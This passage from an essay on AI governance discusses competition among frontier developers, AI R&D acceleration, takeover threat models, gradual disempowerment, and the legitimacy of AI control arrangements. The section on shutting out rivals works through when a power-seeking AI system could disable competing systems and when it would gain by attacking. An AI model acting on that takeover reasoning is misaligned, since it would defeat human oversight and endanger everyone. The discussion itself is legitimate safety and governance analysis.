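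Open models also limit what the leading companies can achieve by holding back. If Anthropic delays its next model or OpenAI shelves one, people can still use the open models they have already downloaded. Holding back helps defenders only if they use the extra time before models that anyone can copy gain similar abilities.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would show how well defences work against each kind of harm. For cyberattacks, security agencies could track how often attackers with good AI get into systems whose owners have followed standard advice. If that rate stays low as open models improve, having many holders of powerful AI is tolerable as far as cyberattacks are concerned. For biology, researchers would have to learn from exercises and natural epidemics whether monitoring, clean air and quick vaccines could contain an engineered outbreak. The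 answers may well differ, and if they do, there would be a case for strict central control over models with dangerous biological abilities and much looser control over the rest.

Testers could find out how alike the developers are by running several companies' frontier models through the same safety tests and counting how often they fail together. If two models each fail 10% of the tests for unrelated reasons, they should fail together on about 1%. If they fail together on 8%, they share most of their flaws, and a second developer provides very little protection.

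Nobody can observe the same company with and without rivals, so the effect of competition on caution will stay hard to measure. Anthropic's 14-day wait offers a partial test. If other developers respond by adding safeguards or delays of their own, that would support Amodei's hopes for a race to the top, but if they use the time to overtake Anthropic and it then drops the wait, that would support the racing model. To tell which has happened, outsiders would need to know when each company starts its training runs and what precautions it takes. No American law yet requires companies to let anyone check both.

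## Would many systems stay many, and stay under human direction?

People who want many competing systems expect several frontier systems to survive once AI becomes very capable, and they expect humans to keep directing them. Either expectation could be wrong even if the other is right. If the world started with five developers and ended up with one, it would have a single authority that nobody had chosen.

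### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose the second-best developer is three months behind the best, and both progress at the ordinary pace. The rival then always has what the leader had three months earlier. The lead is worth money, because many customers want the best model, but it is hard to see how the leader could use it to dominate everyone else.

The same three-month lead matters far more if AI research speeds up tenfold, because the leader then makes 30 months of ordinary progress before the rival's own fast period begins. For comparison, 30 months before December 2026 was June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasons through a problem before answering. The rival is three months behind on the calendar, but its systems are two and a half years of ordinary progress behind the leader's for as long as both keep up the faster pace.

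The rival could reduce this gap by copying. If it learned each of the leader's methods a month after the leader began using it and could apply it at once, the leader would never be more than ten months of ordinary progress ahead.

Outsiders have so far measured a speed-up much smaller than tenfold. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had staff inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). At twice the earlier pace, a three-month lead is worth about six months of earlier progress. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold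 for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information is sensible if faster rivals would be dangerous, but it also slows the copying that helps rivals keep up.

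METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the figure below half. In his model, progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. If AI gave a company ten times as much research labour but no more chips, its progress would speed up only about 3.5 times. A tenfold speed-up from labour alone would take about 66 times as much of it. Tadepalli therefore argues that a company would buy more chips if its researchers became more productive, and that METR's 80% leaves out the effect of those chips.

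Another possible brake is that some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some apparent progress in methods would then come from bigger training runs, and it would stop if a company's computing power stopped growing. Davidson thinks this effect is probably small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

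If Tadepalli is right, a leading developer would find it hard to widen its lead through software alone. But the need for more chips would favour whichever developer could afford the most.

### When a leader could shut out its rivals

A leader with a large advantage would still have to use it before its rivals could protect themselves. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first AI system that seeks power for itself could permanently disable the next one. The answer depends on how far the second system lags behind the first, how long the first needs to plan and carry out an attack, and how long the second needs to prepare a defence. The first system ends up alone if the attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. If the lag is three months and the defence takes one, the first system has four months to plan and carry out its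 attack.

Since nobody knows these times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one an average and a spread. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days and the attack 30, with the same defence time, the chance of a single winner is only 0.3%. But that low figure assumes standard deviations of just three days for the lag and the attack time. If both are ten days instead, with the same averages, the chance rises to 20%.

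In this simple model, it makes no difference whether the systems improve steadily or in a late burst, as long as both follow the same path. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that it does matter. He imagined a project that takes nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own improvement, and then only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival that started six months later would still be three months short of the nine-month point when the leader finished. The two views can be reconciled, because a far more capable leader could presumably plan an attack faster. The late burst would then affect the model by shortening the attack time.

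A system that could win might still decide not to attack. In an invented example, the leader values victory at 100, living alongside its rival at 50, and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if its chance of success is above one in six. If retaliation would make a failed attack worth −200, the chance must be above five in six. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attacks in nearly every case where failure carries no heavy penalty, so they would like to make failure much worse for the attacker.

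Having more rivals also makes it harder for the leader to take over, because it has to divide its effort and beat all of them. A leader with a 70% chance against each of five rivals has only a 17% chance of beating all five, if the results are unrelated. Its chance would be much higher if the rivals all ran software with the same security hole. A system that is unsure whether it is in the lead has another reason to spend time on defence, because a rival may be about to attack it.

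The model rules out bargaining, although wars are costly and both sides would usually do better to agree on the outcome without fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption with two of the political scientist James Fearon's explanations for war: each side may hide its strength, and neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. A leader that had won concessions from a rival would still gain by attacking it later. They accept that large gains from trade might change this.

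The model is about AI systems that act for themselves. It applies less directly to companies, which are run by people and have to obey the law. But a company could remove its rivals without attacking them, by buying them or by persuading a government to require safety measures that only the leading company can afford.

### Chips and mergers

The cost of computing power already keeps most organisations out of frontier AI. MacAskill estimates that the largest training run at the end of the decade will cost $1 trillion, a price that would exclude nearly every company and most states.

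The gap in computing power between the United States and China is large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, and worked out from it how much electricity the chips inside could use. They estimate that the working chips there match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common standard of comparison, though the true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence of national totals, but in a broad search Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips each company produces by their performance and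 find that Huawei's output provides roughly one twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's. They blame American export controls and don't expect Huawei to catch up by 2030.

Mergers could reduce the number of developers further. A very profitable leader could buy its competitors if the antitrust authorities allowed it, as Bostrom's one-company version of OGI assumes they would. Governments might also combine the companies in their own countries for security reasons, as Aschenbrenner expects. But a government can only merge companies it has power over, so national mergers would probably end with an American project and a Chinese one. Reducing those two projects to one would take an agreement, the collapse of one of them, or a decisive strategic advantage, which could turn the project that had it into a world government.

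### How far behind the followers are

China's best models are much closer to the frontier than its data centres are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through their developers. For each open model, it finds when a closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI has made a similar comparison with its own index. A LessWrong analysis from earlier in 2026, *how far behind are open models*, uses 17 separate tests.

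| Comparison | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| LessWrong analysis, tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| LessWrong analysis, tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that some developers of open models train on public test questions or very similar ones. If so, their models look better in public comparisons than they are. According to the LessWrong analysis, the gap is probably even wider on real work. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since.

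The table compares only released models, so its figures could understate how far ahead the leaders are. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. If these companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, open models could seem to catch up with the frontier while falling further behind it.

Even so, a country with far fewer chips has stayed within months of the lead by most of these measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) helps explain how. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training. Kaplan still calls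 computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes experiments. But a new method may spread to other companies when employees change jobs, researchers publish papers, or rivals study a finished model.

This makes it harder to limit the number of developers by controlling chips. MacAskill's draft treaty would allow training outside the international project up to 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, more than ten times what most of those Claude models needed. Belfield had warned that better algorithms would weaken controls on chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) thinks unmonitored computers may soon become dangerous. One reader replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If the project lowered its limit, inspectors would have to look for much smaller training runs in many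 more places.

Companies that are short of chips also have a commercial reason to publish their weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond what Moonshot's own computers could support. But people who download a model may not be able to train the next one, so they depend on some developer continuing to publish weights.

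Physical limits also slow a leader down. If each new model takes three months to train, a developer with a three-month lead can train only one new generation before its rival reaches the leader's current stage, however fast the leader's AI can think. New power stations and chip factories take years to build.

Followers could also combine against the leader by sharing chips and research. European states formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815 and stopped Napoleon from dominating the continent. But this took more than 20 years, and several states made separate peace deals or changed sides during that time. Followers with three months would need to agree beforehand, and the leader could offer each of them a private deal to stay out.

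At the pace METR measured, with rivals only months behind, several systems will probably survive for now. A sustained tenfold speed-up would change that. To detect one early, outsiders would need to know when each company finishes training its best model, even if it never goes on sale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies use their computing power. If AI did more and more of the research and progress sped up while the computing power for experiments stayed level, then limited computing power would be slowing progress less than Tadepalli thinks. Companies could also test this directly by giving some research teams better AI but no extra chips.

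### Losing control without a winner

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several superintelligent systems. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner probably wouldn't share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. They admit that people might still be casualties of a long conflict between the systems. But people could also lose control without any conflict or any AI system trying to take power.

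Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. Votes and laws matter too, but they work better when the people using them could also strike, refuse to fight or stop buying. AI that can do all of this work more cheaply removes that dependence, even if every system does what its owner asks.

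For example, suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and 20% from taxes on companies' profits. A general strike would ruin it within weeks. If AI later does most of the work and these shares are reversed, the same strike would cost the government at most a fifth of its revenue, and it would have more reason to please the AI companies than the strikers. The strikers could still vote, but the companies could pay for better campaigns, and AI systems might write most of the news voters read. Kulveit and colleagues stress these connections because people usually count on one institution to correct another. Governments regulate companies that harm the public, but that fails if the companies have gained too much influence over the government.

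Oil-producing states provide a partial test, because oil also gives governments an income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, autocracies with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies than those without it. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can survive a government's loss of economic dependence on its citizens if they are in place first. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its schools, courts and army, and a government with very capable AI might not.

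Andrew Critch (2021) tells a more extreme story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies start using AI managers because they are faster and cheaper than human executives. Companies that keep human managers lose business, so their shareholders replace the managers too. The automated companies then trade mainly with one another, selling metals, machines and computing power, until nobody can follow what the network is doing. Regulators hesitate to intervene because the companies are still making people richer. By the time everyone agrees that the network is using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, people depend on it too much to stop it.

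In this story, if one company refused to automate, another would take its place. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it continues regardless of who takes part. He concludes that making each AI system obey its owner is not enough, and that researchers should also study how to control the process as a whole.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Critch's story seems to require AI systems that don't really do what their owners want. If a company's AI served its shareholders faithfully, it would warn them that they were about to lose control of the company or run out of water, and help them prevent either. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, objected to *Gradual Disempowerment* on similar grounds. He worries more about a small group of people deliberately seizing power.

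The objection is fairly convincing about the owners. A shareholder with an honest and very capable adviser is unlikely to let her company destroy her water supply by accident. But her adviser might tell her, correctly, that if her company stops alone, its competitors will use up the water anyway. She would need a rule that binds all the companies, and AI could help the owners and governments negotiate one. Critch and his critics differ mainly on whether they would succeed. Most governments knew about overfishing and climate change long before they acted, which suggests that good advice is not always enough.

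Christiano's objection is much weaker for people who don't own AI companies. Faithful AI would serve its owners, and nothing in his argument requires them to care about anybody else. Everyone else would have to rely on their votes, public ownership or the owners' generosity.

A single authority would remove the competition that pushes Critch's companies to automate, but it would not make a government dependent on its citizens again. A government that ran the economy with AI through a public project could lose interest in them just as easily.

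Statisticians could track part of this process now by publishing how much of each government's revenue comes from taxes on wages. It is harder to tell whether people still make decisions or only approve them. If officials accept 99% of an AI system's recommendations, the system may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped checking. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officials' formal authority would be the same in both cases, but in the second their *E* would be close to zero. An agency could find out which is true by inserting a few recommendations it knows are bad and counting how many the officials catch.

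The most important test is whether people can still change course when doing so is expensive. One sign would be a legislature that passed and enforced a rule costing the largest AI companies a good part of their profits. A government could also run a tax office or a port without AI for a week each year and measure how much of the work gets done. If the amount fell every year, the government would be losing the ability to switch the systems off, and it would find out while some staff still remembered how to do the work themselves.

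## Who has a right to decide

Even if a public authority, a set of rival companies or an investors' pool could keep AI safe and under human direction, someone could still ask what entitles it to decide for everyone else. In answer, people usually cite consent, the interests at stake, elections, ownership or good results.

### Five claims

When a company trains a model with a small risk of causing a catastrophe, people who have no dealings with the company bear that risk too. Its customers have accepted its terms of use and its investors have chosen to buy shares, but a farmer in Kenya who has never used AI has agreed to nothing. The company could not ask eight billion people for permission, and if it needed everyone's consent, any one person could stop the training.

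A less demanding idea is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, though not a veto. This suits AI because its dangers cross borders. But nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, as the political theorist Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He concluded that everyone a decision might possibly affect should have a vote, which often means nearly everyone in the world. That seems right for decisions about a model that could help cause a pandemic, but absurd for a school's choice of AI tutor.

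Elections avoid the problem by using an electorate that already exists. The losing side has a reason to accept the result because its votes counted equally. But when the American government licenses a model, only Americans have authorised it.

Owning an AI model gives a company a limited right to make decisions about it. A car's owner may decide who drives it but can't set the speed limit. Similarly, owning a model is a good reason for a company to set its prices and choose its customers, but a poor reason for the company to decide how much danger other people should live with.

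The last claim is that whoever would decide best should decide. Dario Amodei's argument against stopping AI development alone is partly of this kind, since he expects worse results if authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows best therefore has the right to rule. For example, a doctor who knows what a stranger should eat has no right to make him eat it.

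These claims support different decision rights. Ownership may be enough to justify making decisions about access, elections are a better basis for decisions about military use, and the interests of everyone at risk matter most in decisions about training and release.

### A standard for global institutions

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) ask what gives bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund a right to make rules. They distinguish having this right from being widely believed to have it. They also think an institution can have the right without being fully just. People disagree about what justice requires, and if people refused to support any institution that fell short of it, they would lose the institutions they need to make the world more just.

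They reject three simpler standards. The first is that an institution is legitimate if states consent to it. But a tyranny has no right to speak for its people, so its consent can't make an institution legitimate. The second standard, which counts only the consent of democracies, is better, but a weak democracy may have little real choice because staying out of the WTO would harm it too much. Democracies also tend to neglect foreigners. The third standard is world democracy, which would include everyone, but there is no global electorate with a shared political life, and many of the states that would make up a world federation are undemocratic themselves.

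Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard with three parts:

- Consent: democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to support the institution. A few may refuse without making it illegitimate. A body that restrains unjust wars does not need the approval of a democracy that is fighting one.
- Conduct: the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and roughly keeps to its own rules and goals.
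- Openness: outsiders can get the information they need to judge its conduct, and can challenge both its goals and the list of people it has to answer to.

The more of the conduct tests an institution passes, the stronger its claim, though people may reasonably accept one that fails a test if the alternatives are bad enough. Openness matters so much because outsiders usually know less than insiders. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, which gives the buyer reason to assume the worst.

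This standard is meant for institutions that generally cannot coerce anyone. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could coerce everyone, so the standard is a minimum for such a project.

### How the three arrangements do

An American national project would have the consent of one democracy. It would do badly on openness, because the secrecy that protects model weights from spies also keeps critics from learning what the project is doing. It would also have to show that it prevented disasters better than the alternatives, such as a regulator with power over several companies, which might slow the domestic race without a merger. A project governed by many democracies would have broader consent. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would be harder to defend, because living people could challenge its goals only if it found that their idealised selves wanted them to have that power.

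Competing companies do best on openness, although much of that openness comes from outsiders. Buchanan and Keohane observe that officials behave better when many independent groups each hold some information about their institution, because the officials never know what the groups could piece together. Transluce's discovery of the OpenAI intrusions is an example. But this openness depends heavily on the companies' permission. Anthropic, for instance, removed most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative.

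The companies have little public consent for the risks they take in training. Congress has never approved those risks, and its failure to pass a law hardly counts as approval. Other democracies have had even less say. If states were racing instead of companies, each might have its own citizens' consent, but nobody would have authorised the danger that the race created for everyone else.

Members of an ownership-weighted pool have a clear right to decide, because they agreed to the rules and paid for their votes. Buchanan and Keohane's remarks on the World Bank show why this is not enough. The bank has long been accountable to its biggest donors, but that does not ensure that the people its rules affect are heard. MacAskill's consortium, in which one government would have most of the votes, could have the same fault. A small democracy might also join only to avoid losing AI-related trade with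 the members, and an agreement made under that pressure is weak evidence of consent.

Another problem with OGI is that its investors need not represent anybody. Its best defence is Buchanan and Keohane's standard of comparative benefit, under which a better alternative counts against an institution only if people could adopt it without excessive difficulty or harm. Bostrom doubts that governments could create an inclusive world body in time. If he is right, OGI's faults do not by themselves make it illegitimate, but to be legitimate it would still need the consent of democracies and much more openness than companies now offer.

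### Is shareholding fairer than a national project?

Bostrom claims that OGI would spread influence more equally than an American national project. He bases this claim on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B*, where *B* is the area under a curve. The horizontal axis ranks the world's people from the least control to the most, and the curve's height at each point is the share of all control held by the people up to that point. Bostrom assumes that in a national project, Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, share control equally and everyone else has none. The curve therefore stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and the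 Gini coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

His Gini coefficient for world shareholding, 0.90 to 0.92, is a rough estimate. He starts from the coefficient for global wealth, 0.889, and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but about 35% of all wealth.

The comparison leaves out the value of equal votes at home. An American cleaner with no savings would have no vote if shareholders decided, but the same vote as a billionaire in Bostrom's idealised national project. The number of people needed for a majority also matters. Bostrom notes that the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Shares are even more concentrated, so about 1% of the world's people could probably hold a majority of shareholders' votes. A majority in the national project would take 2.1% of the world's people, so by this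 measure the project spreads control about twice as widely.

Owners also often let someone else vote for them. Bostrom cites a 2017 estimate that three fund managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. If a handful of people cast a fraction *f* of all votes and the remaining votes keep the same distribution, a Gini coefficient of *G* rises to 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *G*). The table applies this formula to the fund managers and to a company whose founders hold 50.1% of the votes, as Anthropic's do.

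| Who controls AI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| All Americans equally | 0.96 |
| World shareholders, each casting their own votes | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| World shareholders, with fund managers casting a quarter of the votes | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| World shareholders, with founders casting 50.1% | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| The same, with fund managers casting a quarter of the remaining votes | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| The nine founding countries of MacAskill's consortium, before anyone else has votes | 0.94 |
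| Everyone in the world equally | 0 |

The consortium's figure assumes that each country's votes are shared equally among its people. Fund managers alone do not overturn Bostrom's ranking. A founders' share like Anthropic's removes most of the advantage, and fund managers and a founders' share together remove all of it.

Bostrom can fairly reply that Americans would delegate their control too. If we count fund managers as the holders of their clients' votes, we should also count the president and Congress as the holders of Americans' votes, which raises the national project's Gini coefficient to nearly 1. The result therefore depends on whom we count, so we can't use the coefficients to decide which arrangement is fairer. They do show that a national project would leave out 95.8% of humanity, but OGI would also leave most of those people with almost nothing, because they own few or no shares.

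### A coalition of democracies

In their Forethought note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar give several reasons for limiting an AGI project to democracies. One practical reason is that the United States might go ahead alone rather than give up so much power to a global democracy.

They also argue that including everyone would add little moral diversity, meaning the range of values that influence the future. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

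Counting in factors of ten makes sense if each new person mostly repeats views that others already hold, but the people outside a coalition of rich democracies aren't a random sample. By MacAskill and Hadshar's measure, the roughly 760 million people in MacAskill's nine founding countries are nearly six orders of magnitude ahead of 1,000 people chosen at random from the whole world. Yet the 1,000 would include about 180 Indians and 190 Africans, and would probably hold a wider range of religious and moral views.

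Votes also protect people's interests, and the ordinary count suits that purpose better. Extending the vote from the nine countries to the whole world would give a say to another seven billion people, each with as much to lose as an American.

MacAskill and Hadshar add that neither arrangement would represent most of the beings who matter, because most of them are future people, animals or digital minds. This would be equally true of a dictatorship, so it is no reason to leave out people who could vote now.

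Their most controversial reason is that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of having a strong leader or the army run their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. That gap is concerning, but the survey asked about people's own countries. An Indian who wants a strong Indian prime minister might be horrified by a strong American or Chinese ruler of the world, and supporters of strong leaders in different countries would have trouble agreeing on one. The 31% is also worrying. If one country has most of the votes, the coalition's safety depends mainly on that country staying democratic.

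The case for weighted votes is stronger. With one vote per country, each person in about 100 smaller countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. MacAskill and Hadshar want the weights to be fixed because AI might let a country win more votes by creating millions of digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robot carers.

They admit that fixed weights could become very unfair. Suppose two countries with 60 million and 40 million people get 60% and 40% of the votes, and the second country's population then grows to 240 million. Each of its people would have one-sixth as much influence as a person in the first country. Britain had this problem before 1832, when the almost empty Old Sarum elected two members of Parliament and the growing city of Manchester had none of its own. MacAskill and Hadshar's plan to renegotiate after a set number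 of years could correct the weights, but only if the countries that benefited from them agreed.

### The objection from excluded peoples

People outside the coalition could object that democracy among its members does not protect them. After 1858, the government of India answered to the British Parliament. British voters could influence Parliament, but Indians had no vote in British elections, and the growth of democracy in Britain did not give Britain a right to rule them. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about the present. Democratic governments are supposed to serve their own people, and many of them govern rich countries, so requiring only their consent could work against the interests of the world's poorest people.

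MacAskill and Hadshar's offer of large benefits and assurances answers only part of this objection. An excluded country might receive cheap medicines from the project and still have no say over whether it took a 1% risk of killing everyone. Its people could also reject the argument that a single country would otherwise take control. That danger may give them a reason to prefer the coalition, but it doesn't give the coalition a right to rule them, any more than a kidnapper gains a right over his victim by being gentler than other kidnappers.

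A coalition could meet this objection without putting every decision to a world vote. It could start by admitting large democracies such as India and Brazil, and it could give outsiders a real vote on the few decisions that endanger everyone. Undemocratic countries are a harder case, because a seat for their governments might give their people no voice.

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and states. They think developers and countries would rather slow down together than race, if each could trust the others to hold back. Outside evaluators could check whether they did. But a company's rivals have little reason to trust evaluators the company brings in, who use its definition of danger, so Landemore and Tang also want a witness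 that every side finds credible. An assembly might provide one, but it could not force the US or Chinese government to comply.

### Asking the public about AI's values

The public has so far influenced AI most directly through the values that developers give their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, let a sample of Americans write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

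The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant.

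The researchers used a program to sort participants into two groups by similarity of opinion, then scored each statement by multiplying the probability of agreement in one group by the probability in the other. A statement could therefore be rejected even if most participants agreed with it. Suppose 95% of a group of 700 people and 70% of a group of 300 agree with a statement. That is 87.5% of all participants, but the statement's score is 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.665, which is below the cut-off of 0.723.

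*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large minority from that, but not people who are too few or too scattered to form their own group.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their rules, one using the public's and one using Anthropic's. The two sets of rules shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The models did almost equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer.

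Ordinary people can write workable rules for an AI. But the researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's rules would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between rules. They also removed the statement that an AI should report illegal activity, because the model couldn't do so. The public might want to decide whether AI systems should have that ability. Anthropic was free to ignore the results, though in 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

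In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each read between 5 and 20 chatbot requests and ranked four possible answers to each one. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's rules. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

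By 2026, companies were consulting far more people. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company interviewed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they wanted from AI. But an interview gives users less influence than a vote on the rules, and people who don't use Claude were not included. The company's staff still write the document that sets Claude's values. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that this document puts Anthropic above everyone else who instructs the model, and that its thoroughness makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. The first objection is correct, but the second seems overstated, since critics can argue with published rules more easily than with secret ones.

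American law may make it hard to give this decision to the public. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, is an obstacle to regulating the contents of AI constitutions. Congress might find it easier to regulate what a model can do than to dictate its values.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs much more public participation. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he argues that many decisions about AI do not need democratic authorisation, and that more participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. It would also take time and money, which could create new injustices, and participants could have moral blind spots. He would rather make the agencies that carry out laws more democratic.

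His argument is convincing for a shop's chatbot, which does not need a citizens' assembly. It is weaker for frontier training, because no American agency can currently refuse a training run, so public participation would duplicate little. His remedy could still work there if Congress created an agency with that power and required it to publish its reasons and hear from the public.

### Whom Americans trust

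Two recent polls asked Americans whom they would trust with decisions about AI. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 people, conducted in November and December 2025. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which people picked the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI.

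| | Anthropic | Navigator Research |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% | 48% |
| Federal government | 20% | 33% (a new AI agency) |
| International bodies | 20% | 21% |
| AI companies | 15% | 21% |

The polls' questions differed, so the columns don't show a trend. Independent experts had a clear lead in both polls, and few respondents supported leaving decisions to the companies. Trust in the government was also low, but 71% of respondents in Anthropic's survey said it should have a role in developing and regulating AI, and 66% in Navigator's wanted more regulation.

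*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports a survey in which 69% favoured making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, as Sanders proposes. "Americans" may be too broad, because *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey as one of employees.

These polls measure whether Americans believe an institution has the right to decide, which Buchanan and Keohane distinguish from whether it actually has that right. The answers may also change as people pay more attention to AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold 2026) reports a September poll in which voters of both parties said the public should decide the future of AI, but ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. In Navigator's polls, the share who put AI among their top five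 priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.

The preference for independent experts leaves open who would appoint them. Politicians would probably do so, but *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans trust neither party to do a good job on AI.

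## Can those in control be held to account?

People with the right to decide can still hide mistakes, break promises or exceed their authority, so others need a way to find out and penalize them. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish accountability, which imposes penalties after an act, from checks and balances, which work before it. For example, an American president can veto a bill before it becomes law, but Congress can impeach a president only for something he has already done. Fear of a penalty may still deter abuse beforehand.

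Holding people to account after the fact has a serious limit for AI. If a company trains a model that kills millions of people, a fine won't undo the harm, so decisions that could go that badly wrong need someone's approval beforehand. Accountability is more useful for near misses, broken rules and abuses that people can survive, where punishment may prevent something worse.

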